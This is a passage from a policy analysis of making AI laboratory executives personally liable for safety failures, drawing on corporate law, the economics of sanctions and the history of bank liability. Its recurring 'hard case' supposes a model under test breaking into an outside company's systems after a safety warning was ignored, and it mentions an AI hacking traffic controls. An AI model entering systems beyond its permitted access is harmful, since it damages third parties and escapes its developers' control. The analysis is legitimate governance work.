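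The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would close this gap by treating an AI system's conduct as the conduct of the company that controls it and benefits from it. Slabe objects that the company's precautions would then not affect its guilt, and that prosecutors would have to infer a guilty mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, which may be hard to prove. Slabe instead proposes a new offense. A company would be guilty if an AI system it developed and deployed, even internally, caused harm above a set threshold, unless the company proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. If this laboratory were tried for that offense, the ignored warning would be the central evidence.

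The offense Slabe proposes is a form of corporate criminal liability, so only the company would be on trial. Slabe argues that a conviction still affects the people behind a company, because shareholders lose money and officers' careers suffer. These indirect losses are a weaker and less certain threat to an executive than a personal sanction. An executive who had already left with a large bonus might barely be affected by the conviction.

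### Wrongs in which an officer took part

The oldest form of personal liability is liability for one's own wrongs, which needs no special statute. If the manager of a bakery company carelessly drives its van into a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the manager as well as the company. Limited liability protects people from the company's debts, but not from this kind of claim. The same principle applies in criminal law. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court described an established rule that employees are personally guilty of a crime the company commits through their act or omission.

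Executives who take part in wrongdoing can be liable for it even if they own no shares. "Piercing the corporate veil" is a separate doctrine under which a court makes owners pay a company's debts, typically because the company was a sham or the owners treated its money as their own. Owners can be liable this way even if they did nothing wrong themselves. A court is unlikely to pierce the veil of a large AI laboratory that has outside investors and keeps proper accounts.

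In the hard case, the head of research took part by running the test after the warning, and the hacked company could sue them for negligence. The company might lose, because American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. The chief executive has a better defense, having moved the release date without ordering an unsafe test, but the hacked company could argue that the new date left no time for a safe one. The head of safety's only possible fault was not taking the warning further.

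### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

Under some American laws that protect public health, a court can convict an executive who neither took part in an offense nor knew about it. The US Supreme Court upheld such a conviction in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them. The government charged him and the company with shipping adulterated and misbranded drugs, a misdemeanor. The jury could not agree about the company but found Dotterweich guilty on all three counts.

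An appeals court reversed the conviction, holding that only the company could be guilty unless it was a mere screen for Dotterweich. That exception is close to the test for piercing the veil. The US Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the food and drug law did not require awareness of wrongdoing and that, because a company can act only through people, everyone with "a responsible share" in the illegal shipment was guilty. The Court reasoned that if only companies faced punishment, people in an illicit trade would treat the penalties as a license fee. Tsetis made much the same complaint about AI companies in 2026.

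The Court declined to define which employees had a responsible share, and left the question to prosecutors, judges and juries. Justice Murphy argued in dissent that guilt is personal and that nothing showed Dotterweich had known about the drugs. Murphy also thought that Congress should have named corporate officers if it wanted to punish them. The Senate's version of the 1906 food and drug law had a clause naming them, but Congress left it out of the final Act. Lawmakers could avoid this dispute by stating in an AI statute which officers it covers.

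The defendant in *Park* was chief executive of a much larger company, Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to Park about unsanitary conditions at a warehouse in Philadelphia. In late 1971 its inspectors found rodents at Acme's warehouse in Baltimore. When they returned in March 1972, conditions had improved, but rodents had still contaminated some of the food. Acme pleaded guilty. Park testified that sanitation was a job for "dependable subordinates" and that a vice president was already dealing with the problem. The jury convicted Park on five counts, and the court fined him $50 on each.

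The US Supreme Court upheld the conviction, holding that prosecutors must show that the executive's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation, and that the executive failed to do so. Executives who argue that they were powerless to prevent the violation must produce some evidence, but the government still has to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. The Court said the law demands "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance" but not the impossible. The 1970 letter undermined Park's defense, because largely the same people were responsible for sanitation in both cities.

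No existing law would let prosecutors use the doctrine in the hard case, because the doctrine does not remove the intent requirement from hacking laws. But suppose Congress made it a misdemeanor for a laboratory to let a model enter outside systems without permission, regardless of what anyone knew. The chief executive had the authority to delay the release or order a check of the test environment, so ignorance would be no defense. The head of research would also be guilty, since the doctrine can cover several people at once. The head of safety would be guilty if they had the authority to stop the test but only wrote a memo. If they could only give advice, they would have a defense, because they were powerless to prevent the violation.

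An executive probably could not escape liability by arguing that nobody knows how to contain a very capable model, because a laboratory that cannot contain a model can still choose not to run it. The doctrine could therefore discourage some tests and releases altogether and make the rest safer.

### False certification

Another way to deal with ignorance is to make executives put what they know in writing. Congress did this for company accounts in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after large accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 (US Code 2010) requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every annual and quarterly report. They state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material untruth, and that it fairly presents the company's finances. They also state that they have designed internal controls to bring important information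 to their attention, that they have evaluated those controls within the previous 90 days, and that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in those controls and any fraud involving managers.

Section 906, listed in the US Code as *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* (2021), requires a second, shorter statement and carries criminal penalties. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the section's requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If the executive also acted willfully, the maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years.

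An executive who signs in honest ignorance commits no crime under section 906. But section 302 makes such ignorance harder to maintain, because a chief executive who has never looked at the company's controls cannot truthfully certify having evaluated them in the past 90 days.

Neither section would apply to the break-in itself, because both concern financial reports. If an AI law had required a safety certificate before the test, the chief executive's liability would have depended on the certificate's wording. They could truthfully have certified that they knew of no unresolved safety concern, but not that they had asked the head of safety for objections and read the reply. Signing the second statement would have been a knowing falsehood, punishable even if the test had gone well. The head of research would have escaped liability unless the law required their signature too.

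Under Section 302, a company also cannot weaken the legal force of its executives' certificates by reincorporating outside the United States. A similar clause in an AI law could stop a developer from escaping the law by moving its legal home abroad.

### Britain's duty of responsibility

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, introduced in 2016 after the financial crisis, makes financial firms decide who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and a regulator must normally approve the appointment in advance. The "certification" in the name refers to a firm's yearly confirmation that certain less senior staff are fit for their jobs, not to executives certifying reports.

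The duty of responsibility comes from *Part V Performance of Regulated Activities* of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. A senior manager is guilty of misconduct if the firm broke a regulatory requirement and the manager was responsible for the activity where this happened but did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. The standard is similar to negligence. The Act separately covers employees and directors who were knowingly concerned in a breach.

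The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) explains in its enforcement guidance, *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action*, how it applies the duty. To establish who was responsible, it compares the firm's official documents with evidence of how the firm worked in practice, such as emails and minutes. It then considers what the manager knew or should have known, whether they delegated to a competent person and supervised the work, and whether they monitored highly profitable business closely enough. The FCA must prove misconduct, and will not discipline managers merely because something went wrong in their area.

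Britain's regime does not cover AI laboratories. If an equivalent regime did, the head of research would be in the most trouble, because they knew about the danger and ran the test anyway. The case against the chief executive would depend on what they should have known. Moving the date without asking which tests would be cut short looks unreasonable. A chief executive who had asked, but was misled by the head of research, would probably not be liable. Under a *Park*-style offense, however, the same person would be guilty unless they had been powerless to prevent the violation. The head of safety might have to explain why they did not go to the chief executive when the head of research ignored the warning.

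The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) aims to halve the regime's regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability. The government plans to require advance approval for fewer appointments and to take the yearly checks on less senior staff out of legislation. Its list of legislative changes does not include the duty of responsibility, but does include repealing the detailed provisions on statements of responsibilities. Regulators could write their own requirements instead. If those are looser, the FCA may find it harder to show who was in charge of what.

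### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors and officers owe the company a duty of oversight. The company therefore receives any damages for a breach, even when shareholders sue on its behalf.

The Delaware Court of Chancery traces the history of directors' duty of oversight in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023). In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that directors did not have to search for wrongdoing that they had no reason to suspect. But in the *Caremark* case of 1996, Chancellor Allen held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that keeps them informed, including about whether the company is obeying the law. Directors can now breach the duty either by making no attempt to set up such a system or by consciously ignoring its warnings. Both require bad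 faith, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. Allen defended the high standard partly by arguing that it makes qualified people more willing to join boards.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court revived a lawsuit against the directors and two officers of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker. Sullivan & Cromwell (2019) report that the case followed a contamination incident linked to three deaths. Blue Bell had some safety programs and nominally complied with food regulations. But according to JD Supra, the complaint alleged that its board had no committee on food safety and no process for discussing it. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that nominal compliance did not show that the board itself had a system for monitoring safety.

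The Court of Chancery let a similar claim proceed in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), after two crashes of the 737 Max. Vice Chancellor Zurn faulted the board for making no good-faith effort to monitor safety, but dismissed the claims against Boeing's executives (Fortune, 2021). Zurn acknowledged that the passengers and their families were the main victims, although the lawsuit concerned the billions of dollars that the company and its investors had lost.

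The *McDonald's* ruling made clear that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. Shareholders had sued David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, alleging that he had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had committed harassment himself. The Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the claim to proceed, holding that officers must respond to warnings within their own area or report them upward, and might have to report an especially serious warning from outside it. Five weeks later the court dismissed the claims against the directors. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the shareholders had criticized the directors' response to the warnings but had not shown bad faith.

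The *McDonald's* opinion also discusses *Tower Air*, a 2005 federal appeals case with facts close to the hard case. The airline's director of safety had allegedly told its officers about maintenance problems, and they had done nothing. The appeals court held that bad faith was the only explanation for doing nothing when lives were at stake.

A head of research who ignored a written warning about a test environment is in a similar position, though fewer lives are obviously at stake. If they had responded with a safeguard that proved too weak, the claim would probably fail, because a poor response is not bad faith. The chief executive, who received no warning, would be liable only for making no real effort to ensure that safety problems were reported to them. The directors might also be liable if the board had no process for discussing the safety of the company's models, since model safety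 is surely as important to an AI laboratory as food safety is to an ice cream maker.

The hacked company would receive nothing from such a case. The laboratory could recover only its own losses, which might be small. Hugging Face, for instance, formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. Shareholders would also have to overcome the board's control of the claim, usually by showing that asking the directors to sue would be futile.

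More fundamentally, the duty of oversight does little to slow racing because it lets boards take lawful risks for profit. In the two-developer example, hurrying raised a developer's expected profit while outsiders bore most of the danger. A board that fully understood this danger and hurried for the profit would not breach the duty as long as the company obeyed the law.

### Bans from office and recovery of pay

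American courts can bar people who commit securities fraud from serving as officers or directors of public companies. Congress made this easier in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act by lowering the test from "substantial unfitness" to "unfitness". In Britain, regulators can ban people from financial work if they are not "fit and proper". The break-in in the hard case would not by itself lead to an American ban, but lying to investors about it might.

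Section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley also allows recovery of pay. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and chief financial officer must repay any bonuses and share-based pay they received in the 12 months after the faulty accounts came out, along with any profit from selling the company's shares in that period. The section does not specify that the misconduct must be their own. A chief executive who received a $1 million salary and a $4 million bonus in those 12 months, and made a $10 million profit from selling shares, would have to repay $14 million and could keep the salary.

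Section 304 would not apply to the hard case either, because a break-in does not normally make a company's past accounts wrong. An AI law could instead require executives to repay any bonus tied to a model's release if the model escaped during testing. This would make an earlier release less rewarding, and nobody would have to prove what the chief executive knew. But a founder who takes no bonus and never sells shares would have nothing to repay. A ban would threaten that founder more, because it would take away control of the company.

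## Why punish the executive as well as the company

A company that pays for all the harm it causes has good reason to control its own managers. It can fire them or withhold their bonuses if they cut corners, and it usually knows more about what they did than a court could discover. It also has more money than they do. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) gives this as a main reason for holding companies liable. The case for punishing executives too therefore depends on what a company cannot or will not do to its managers.

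### When fining the company is enough

Segerson and Tietenberg (1992), in *The Structure of Penalties in Environmental Enforcement*, model a company that decides how much to produce and a manager who decides how carefully to handle hazards such as waste. If the company can observe the manager's care and adjust pay to match, the state can fine either one with the same result. A fined company cuts the pay of a careless manager, and a manager who faces fines demands more pay from a company that makes the job riskier. Fining both for the full damage would charge twice for the same harm.

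This equivalence can fail when damage takes years to appear, when pay is inflexible, or when the fine is large compared with the manager's earnings. The last condition applies to an AI catastrophe, since no salary could cover a $1 trillion loss.

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, illustrate the problem using a much smaller accident. A worker might cause $500,000 of harm, with a probability of 4 percent if careless and 1 percent if careful. Care costs the worker $2,000 and prevents $15,000 of expected harm. The company pays for every accident, but it can at most withhold the worker's wages for a year, about $32,000. Care cuts the chance of losing those wages by 3 percentage points, which is worth only about $970 to the worker, so the worker is careless. The company expects to pay $50,000 per worker, $30,000 in wages and $20,000 in damages.

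Now the state also fines the worker $100,000 after any accident. The worker has about $133,000 to lose, so the worker takes care, which is worth $4,000 to them. The company must pay the worker an extra $1,000 for the risk of a fine and $2,000 for the effort of being careful. The fine still leaves the company better off in this example, because its total costs fall to $38,000, or to $37,000 if the state subtracts the fine from the company's damages.

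The state can take more from an employee than the company can because it can jail people who don't pay. People facing jail will borrow from relatives, whereas a company that sues a former employee has to find the employee's assets first. If even the largest fine is too small, Polinsky and Shavell would add a prison sentence, as long as imprisonment does not burden society too much.

They would also make the company pay for every accident, so that its prices reflected the harm its work still causes, but punish its employees only if they had been careless. An employee who can avoid punishment completely by meeting a standard has a strong reason to meet it, and if every employee does, none of them will go to prison.

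### When the company wants speed

The company in that example wants its workers to be careful, but a racing developer may not. In the two-developer example, a developer that can pay only $500 billion in damages still gains $10 billion on average by going fast, so its board is more likely to reward an executive for hurrying than to punish them for it.

Mullin and Snyder (2005), in *Targeting Employees for Corporate Crime and Forbidding Their Indemnification*, study cases like this, where the wrong benefits the company and employees commit it only because the company gives them an incentive to. They find that sanctions on employees strengthen deterrence when the company cannot afford a large enough fine. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, similarly sees managers' liability for ordinary accidents as a backstop when the company has too little money.

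Managers' interests can also diverge from the company's even when the company can pay. Arlen and Kraakman note that managers of public companies bear much of the burden of preventing wrongdoing but do not directly bear the company's liability for it. Their interests diverge further when the company is failing. Discussing securities fraud, Kraakman reports that company liability may do little to deter top managers who expect bankruptcy. Managers of an AI start-up that is about to run out of money might gamble on an early release for the same reason.

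### The executive's calculation

A sanction deters an executive if it exceeds the executive's own gain divided by the added chance of punishment. In the two-developer example, going fast gains a developer $30 billion and raises the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points. A founder with 1 percent of that gain stands to win $300 million. Suppose a personal sanction follows only half of all catastrophes, because in the other half nobody can prove who was at fault. Going fast then raises the founder's chance of punishment by 2 percentage points, so the sanction must feel to the founder like a loss of more than $15 billion.

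If the law punishes the founder for skipping a required safety test, whether or not anything goes wrong, and inspectors detect half of all skipped tests, the sanction only has to feel as bad to the founder as losing $600 million. The table gives the same figures for a manager with 0.01 percent of the gain and for the company.

| Who faces the sanction | Gain from speed | Loss needed if it follows half of catastrophes | Loss needed if it follows half of skipped tests |
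|---|---|---|---|
| Founder with 1 percent | $300 million | $15 billion | $600 million |
| Manager with 0.01 percent | $3 million | $150 million | $6 million |
| Company | $30 billion | $1,500 billion | $60 billion |

Punishing the skipped test requires a sanction 25 times smaller in every row. The founder's share of the $100 billion prize is $1 billion, so taking all of it would cover a $600 million sanction but fall far short of a $15 billion one. A manager might well consider a few years in prison worse than losing $6 million.

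Disgrace reduces the prison sentence needed to deter carelessness. Segerson and Tietenberg's formula for a prison term that punishes only carelessness divides the private benefit of carelessness by the chance of punishment, then by one plus a number for how bad disgrace feels relative to prison. The amount of damage does not affect the result. If disgrace feels half as bad as prison, the founder's sentence has to feel like a loss of $400 million instead of $600 million.

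The table also suggests why an executive might be easier to deter than a company. Executives receive only part of the gain from moving faster, so the threat of a much smaller penalty can outweigh their share, as long as the company does not compensate them for the penalty.

Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, illustrates the general argument for punishing acts with one that brings a benefit of 50 and has a 10 percent chance of causing 1,000 of harm. A sanction imposed only when harm occurs cannot deter anyone with assets below 500, but one that is certain to follow the act can deter anyone with at least 50. Psychology also gives a reason to punish conduct. Arlen and Kraakman cite evidence that a likely small fine deters people more than an unlikely large one, even when the average cost is the same.

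### What punishing conduct assumes

The lower figures assume that speed is dangerous because it means skipping the test. If the required tests would remove only 1 of the 4 extra points of risk, an executive could pass them all, release early and leave the other 3 points in place. Shavell accordingly recommends waiting until harm occurs to punish when the state knows much less about the danger than the people creating it. For example, officials who can't tell how dangerous an exposed live wire is can still punish whoever left it there once someone is hurt. Regulators probably know less than frontier developers about which tests matter, and this is a reason to keep some harm-based liability as well.

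The sanction needed to deter the founder also depends on how often inspectors catch skipped tests. If they caught only 5 percent, the sanction would have to feel like losing $6 billion. If they caught only 2 percent, punishing the skipped test would have no advantage over punishing the catastrophe. Inspectors would therefore need access to test records, but they would not need to catch every breach.

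Garoupa and Obidzinski find in *The Scope of Punishment* that punishing conduct also means punishing more people. In the example, half of the executives who skipped a test would face a sanction. If they could be punished only after a catastrophe, 2.5 percent of them would be, because a fast developer has a 5 percent risk of catastrophe and half of catastrophes lead to a sanction. Many of those punished for skipping a test would have caused no harm, which voters and juries might find unfair.

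In *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, the economist Baker (2026) compares AI executives to drunk drivers, whom courts jail because drinking makes an accident far more likely. But frontier AI testing still lacks a clear standard like the legal blood alcohol limit that police test drivers against. Baker distrusts the federal officials who might set one and relies mainly on state prosecutors and civil suits after a disaster.

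Baker expects disasters such as an AI system hacking a city's traffic controls to be much more common than extinction, so punishing only after harm occurs is less of a problem for them. If speed raised the chance of such a disaster by 40 percentage points instead of 4, the founder's sanction would need to feel like a loss of $1.5 billion instead of $15 billion.

Tsetis, who ran a company that made hair-growth supplements, argues from experience that a checklist specifies what a company must test, while personal liability "makes you worry about what isn't on the list". This is a good argument against relying only on required tests, but it rests on one founder's recollection of an industry whose products can't cause harm on the scale of a city. Tsetis's investments in AI companies don't clearly bias the argument toward leniency or severity, because Tsetis thinks accountability would help those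 companies by making people trust them.

### Who pays the executive's fine

A fine may not deter an executive if the company pays it. Section 145 of Delaware's corporation law, *Indemnification of officers, directors, employees and agents; insurance*, lets a company cover an executive's legal expenses, judgments, fines and settlements when outsiders sue or the government prosecutes. The executive must have acted in good faith and, in a criminal case, had no reasonable cause to think the conduct unlawful. When shareholders sue on the company's behalf, the company cannot pay the judgment, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 145*. But section 145 also lets the company buy insurance against liabilities it could not pay itself.

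Section 102(b)(7) of the same law lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages to the company or its shareholders for carelessness. Since 2022 the charter can also excuse senior officers, except when the company sues them or shareholders sue on its behalf. The charter cannot excuse bad faith or knowing violations of the law, so it would not protect a chief executive who knowingly signed a false safety certificate. It also has no effect on criminal penalties or claims by outside victims.

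Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance covers much of the remaining financial risk. *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk* (Baker and Griffith, 2007) reports that every public company that responded to a 2005 survey had bought it. The paper also cites research finding that outside directors, who sit on the board but do not work for the company, had made personal payments after a trial only once since 1980. That figure does not cover chief executives, who are closer to the decisions.

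Insurers could restore some of the lost deterrence by charging badly run companies more. Baker and Griffith interviewed 41 people in the directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance business and found that insurers try to price this way, looking especially at a company's culture and the character of its managers. But the company usually pays the premium, so an increase barely affects the executive.

Insurers could also supervise the executives they cover. However, *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (Baker and Griffith, 2006) found that insurers did not monitor companies' governance during the life of a policy or manage the costs of defending claims. It attributes this partly to managers, who buy the cover for self-serving reasons. This may be changing in at least one area, as *D&O Insurers as Climate Governance Monitors* (2024) argues that insurers have begun to monitor how companies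 manage climate risk.

German law shows how insurance can weaken even a severe liability rule. Company managers there are liable for simple negligence, must prove that they acted diligently and face unlimited damages. But Wagner's *Officers’ and Directors’ Liability Under German Law* calls the regime a Potemkin village, because managers have comprehensive insurance and companies systematically fail to enforce their claims against them.

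An executive's fine for forbidden conduct is especially easy for the company to pay, because the company is still solvent when inspectors find a skipped test, whereas it may be bankrupt after a catastrophe. The founder's $600 million fine is only 2 percent of the $30 billion that the company gains from speed. The obvious remedy is to forbid companies to pay these fines, and Mullin and Snyder report that several settlements with the US Securities and Exchange Commission contained such a ban.

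Mullin and Snyder think a general ban on companies paying their employees' fines is usually a mistake. Courts sometimes punish honest companies and their staff, and in Mullin and Snyder's model a ban burdens honest companies more than criminal ones. They make an exception for cases where a ban would give an employee a reason to testify against the company in return for a smaller fine. However, their model assumes the state can set fines high enough to deter violations. The state could hardly fine a developer $60 billion for one skipped test, so the case for a ban is probably stronger for frontier AI.

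A ban on reimbursing the founder's fine would not stop the company from raising the founder's pay in advance. If the chance of detection is 50 percent, a $600 million fine costs the founder $300 million on average, or 1 percent of the company's gain. Prison and a ban from office are harder to offset because nobody else can serve the sentence, though a company can still offer someone a fortune to risk it.

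The best argument for punishing both the executive and the developer is that the threat to the executive is weakest when the developer still profits from speed, because it then has a reason to compensate the executive for breaking the rules. If the developer had to pay for all the harm from a catastrophe, it would lose an average of $10 billion by going fast and would no longer have that reason.

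### Over-caution and misplaced blame

An executive who receives a small part of the gain but faces the whole sanction may reject releases that are good for society. Suppose a safe, lawful release is worth $3 million to the manager in the table and $30 billion to the company. The manager sees a 5 percent chance of a wrongful conviction and would give up $100 million to avoid one. The expected loss of $5 million exceeds the manager's $3 million gain, so the manager blocks the release. Polinsky and Shavell accept that legal errors can cause excessive care and the loss of worthwhile activities, especially when employees dislike risk. Kraakman cites the argument that moving liability from managers to the company protects against this.

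People who want to slow the race may welcome some extra caution, but it does harm if, for example, it delays a model that would help doctors diagnose cancer. A law could reduce this problem by protecting executives who complete the required tests and report the results honestly. But the clearer that protection is, the less reason executives have to look for dangers the tests don't cover, which are the ones that worry Tsetis.

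Someone junior may also take the blame. If the law punishes whoever approves a skipped test, the founder can ask a manager to approve it. The manager needs only about $3 million to accept a 50 percent chance of a sanction that feels like losing $6 million, and the founder gains $300 million. Few companies would put such a payment in a contract, but promoting managers who cooperate would have much the same effect. Safety staff are also at risk, because their warnings prove they knew about the danger.

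The law can make it harder for executives to shift blame to subordinates by requiring the chief executive's own signature and by protecting advisers who had no power to stop a release. Prosecutors can also offer junior staff leniency for evidence against their superiors, which works best if the company cannot pay their fines. But Polinsky and Shavell note that individual responsibility can be difficult to establish within a team. A sanction that reliably reached only middle managers would do little to change a founder's decision.

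### Reasons not to know

Punishing people for ignoring a known danger gives them a reason not to find out about it. Liability can similarly discourage companies from monitoring themselves. Kraakman summarizes earlier work by Arlen showing that internal monitoring prevents some wrongdoing but makes a company more likely to face liability for the rest. Suppose a developer commits 10 safety violations a year and the authorities discover 2 of them. An internal audit would cut the number to 6 but leave records that led the authorities to 3 of those. The developer would then be penalized for 3 violations instead of 2, so it would be better off without the audit. Hamdani and Klement find that harsh penalties on an entire professional firm might discourage monitoring within it.

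Arlen and Kraakman's solution is a high penalty with a discount for companies that monitor themselves and report what they find. If the fine in this example is $100 million per violation, the developer pays $200 million without the audit and $300 million with it. If doing the audit halves the fine, the developer pays $150 million and has a reason to do it. The company must still pay something, because otherwise it would have too little reason to prevent violations.

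Executives would need a similar arrangement. The law could punish them for failing to run a test or keep its results, so that ignorance would no longer be a defense, and treat them more leniently if they reported a problem promptly. People could still discuss their doubts by phone instead of in writing, and a company could still choose tests that were unlikely to find anything.

### Who would take the job

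Personal liability might also leave top jobs to reckless people, because those who underestimate the danger would fear punishment least. Suppose one candidate for chief executive thinks going fast adds 4 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and another thinks it adds only 0.4. If a $15 billion sanction follows half of catastrophes, the first candidate would expect going fast to cost them $300 million on average, while the second would expect it to cost only $30 million. The second would accept the job for less money and would probably go fast.

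Punishing conduct reduces this difference. If the sanction for skipping a test is $600 million and both candidates expect inspectors to detect half of all skipped tests, both face an expected cost of $300 million, whatever they think about catastrophe. A candidate who intends to run the tests has little to fear except a mistaken conviction. But some people may also be overconfident about escaping detection.

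Polinsky and Shavell predict that employees who face fines will demand higher pay. Their model assumes that all employees are identical, so it cannot be used to predict whether cautious people would leave. Frontier developers can afford higher salaries, but money may not persuade someone who fears prison for an honest mistake. A ban from office could improve the mix of people in charge by removing executives who had broken the rules.

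## Evidence on personal liability from banking, company reporting, food and drugs, and workplaces

If personal liability works, people with more to lose should take fewer risks. Banking offers the best test, because lawmakers in different places and at different times have changed how much bankers and bank owners stood to lose. In each case, it matters whether risk fell, whether useful activity such as lending or research also fell, and whether people changed their behavior or only their paperwork. None of the studies below covers companies racing for a dominant position in a new technology.

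### New England bankers, 1867 to 1880

Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, compared bankers who stood to lose different amounts if their bank failed, depending on when they had married. Under the old rules, much of a wife's property passed to her husband at marriage, and his creditors could take it. New marital property laws protected that property from his creditors, but only for couples who married after the laws passed. Suppose two bankers each own $20,000 and have wives who brought $30,000 to the marriage. If the bank failed, the one who married before the law could lose $50,000, while the one who married after it could lose only $20,000.

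The bankers with less to lose ran riskier banks. They borrowed more for each dollar of capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. Their banks also lost more capital and deposits in the Long Depression of 1873 to 1878, so the difference was not just in the accounting. Koudijs and colleagues found no evidence that limiting bankers' liability raised investment in the surrounding county, which suggests that the extra risk produced little useful growth.

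The effects were largest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most. Age alone would not explain that pattern, although bankers who married after the laws probably tended to be younger, and young bankers may take more risks anyway.

These bankers also faced an unusually direct threat, because D&O insurance did not exist yet. A modern law that left this insurance in place would probably have a weaker effect.

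### Double liability of bank shareholders

American bank shareholders also used to risk losing more than their investment. Under double liability, the owner of a share with a face value of $100 could lose the share and owe up to another $100 to the failed bank's creditors. Congress imposed the rule on all national banks in 1863, and by 1930 it also applied to state-chartered banks in 34 states. Lawmakers abandoned it after the Great Depression.

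Suppose a bank's shares are worth their face value of $100. The bank can make a set of loans with an even chance of gaining $130 or losing $180 per share. With ordinary limited liability, shareholders can lose only $100 and depositors lose the other $80, so shareholders gain an average of $15 per share from the loans. With double liability, shareholders bear the whole $180 and lose an average of $25 per share.

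Early studies mostly found the effect this example predicts. *The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking* (Esty, 1998) used data from 1900 to 1915 and found that banks under stricter liability rules held a smaller proportion of risky assets and had less volatile share values. They were also less likely to add risky assets when their net worth was falling, which is when a bank with limited liability has the most reason to take risks. *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (Grossman, 2001) compared states with and without double liability and concluded that it reduced risk-taking but did not guarantee stability when distress was widespread.

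Mitchener and Richardson, in *Does Skin in the Game Reduce Risk Taking?*, found that banks in states with extra liability borrowed less and made fewer loans per dollar of capital, so they could survive larger losses. But fewer loans also means less credit for farms and shops, so some useful activity probably fell along with the risk.

States with double liability may have differed from other states in other ways, such as how closely they supervised banks, so comparisons between states may not isolate the effect of liability. Some studies also point in the opposite direction. *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline* (Anderson, Barth and Choi, 2018) cites Macey and Miller's finding that banks with double liability operated with less capital, and Bodenhorn's finding that banks borrowed more after adopting it. Those banks may not have been more dangerous to depositors, because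 if shareholders owe another $100 per share when a bank fails, the bank can hold less capital and still give depositors similar protection.

The largest measured effect comes from the Great Depression. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, 2021) describes research by Aldunate and three co-authors that compared nearby state-chartered banks of similar size under different liability rules. To allow for local economic conditions, the researchers also used national banks in the same states, all of which had double liability. Distress, which included closures, takeovers, temporary suspensions and emergency share issues, was 29 percent more common at banks with ordinary limited liability. Those banks were 69 percent more likely to be taken over and 20 percent more likely to close permanently.

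However, these banks had not borrowed more or held less cash just before the Depression. Aldunate suggests they might have made riskier loans in the 1920s, or gambled more after their first losses. Alternatively, their depositors may have been quicker to panic.

Anderson and colleagues compared state banks in New York, which had double liability, with state banks in New Jersey, which had only limited liability. All the banks were in the same Federal Reserve district and had to follow the same federal rules, and national banks in each state served as a control. The study found no significant difference in how much cash or capital the banks held between 1925 and 1929. But during the Depression, depositors withdrew money faster from the banks with limited liability, which lost an extra 2.75 percentage points of their deposits every six months. That was a big difference, since the median bank's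 deposits shrank by 2.79 percent over a typical six months.

The study covers only two states, and cash and capital ratios would not show whether a bank was making bad loans. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that more careful managers explain the whole 29 percent. Depositors who expected shareholders to pay had less reason to rush to withdraw their money, and a bank that avoids a run is more likely to survive. Those depositors also had less reason to watch the bank in good times, which could have encouraged it to take more risk.

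Neither of these depositor effects would matter much for a catastrophe caused by AI, because most of the victims would be strangers to the developer, with no deposits to withdraw or other means of disciplining it beforehand. The effect on people who controlled the bank therefore carries over best to AI.

That effect seems to have depended on who owned the shares. Bank managers in the 1920s often had large holdings, and Aldunate conjectures that double liability worked mainly by making these managers bear more of the losses. Anderson and colleagues cite earlier studies that found the rule became less effective in the 1920s as ownership spread to more people. A shareholder with ten shares can be ruined by a bank's decisions without having any influence over them. This supports holding the people who make the decisions liable, as advocates of executive liability propose.

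A modern law could not simply copy double liability, because American companies now often give their shares a face value of a fraction of a cent. It would have to base liability on some other amount, such as what investors originally paid.

### What changes in a race

A banker who turned down risky loans in the 1920s gave up some profit but could usually stay in business. Suppose the bank were instead in a race, where refusing the loans in the example above would permanently lose its customers to a rival, at a cost of $60 per share. Double liability would no longer stop shareholders from making the loans, because an average loss of $25 is better than a certain loss of $60.

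Bankers in 1930 had also seen other banks fail, so they could easily imagine losing their houses to creditors, but no AI executive has seen a developer cause a catastrophe.

These differences suggest that the same increase in executives' personal liability would slow a frontier developer less than it restrained a bank. The comparison with banks is more useful for the many routine releases that do not decide the race.

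### Britain's senior managers regime

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime is a closer model for an AI law because it assigns duties to named executives. But evaluations of the regime rely mainly on what people in finance said about it and do not compare bank losses with and without it.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks and insurers, surveyed 140 firms and interviewed practitioners for its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). Ninety-four percent of the senior managers who answered thought the regime had improved behavior in the industry. About 70 percent of the PRA's supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account.

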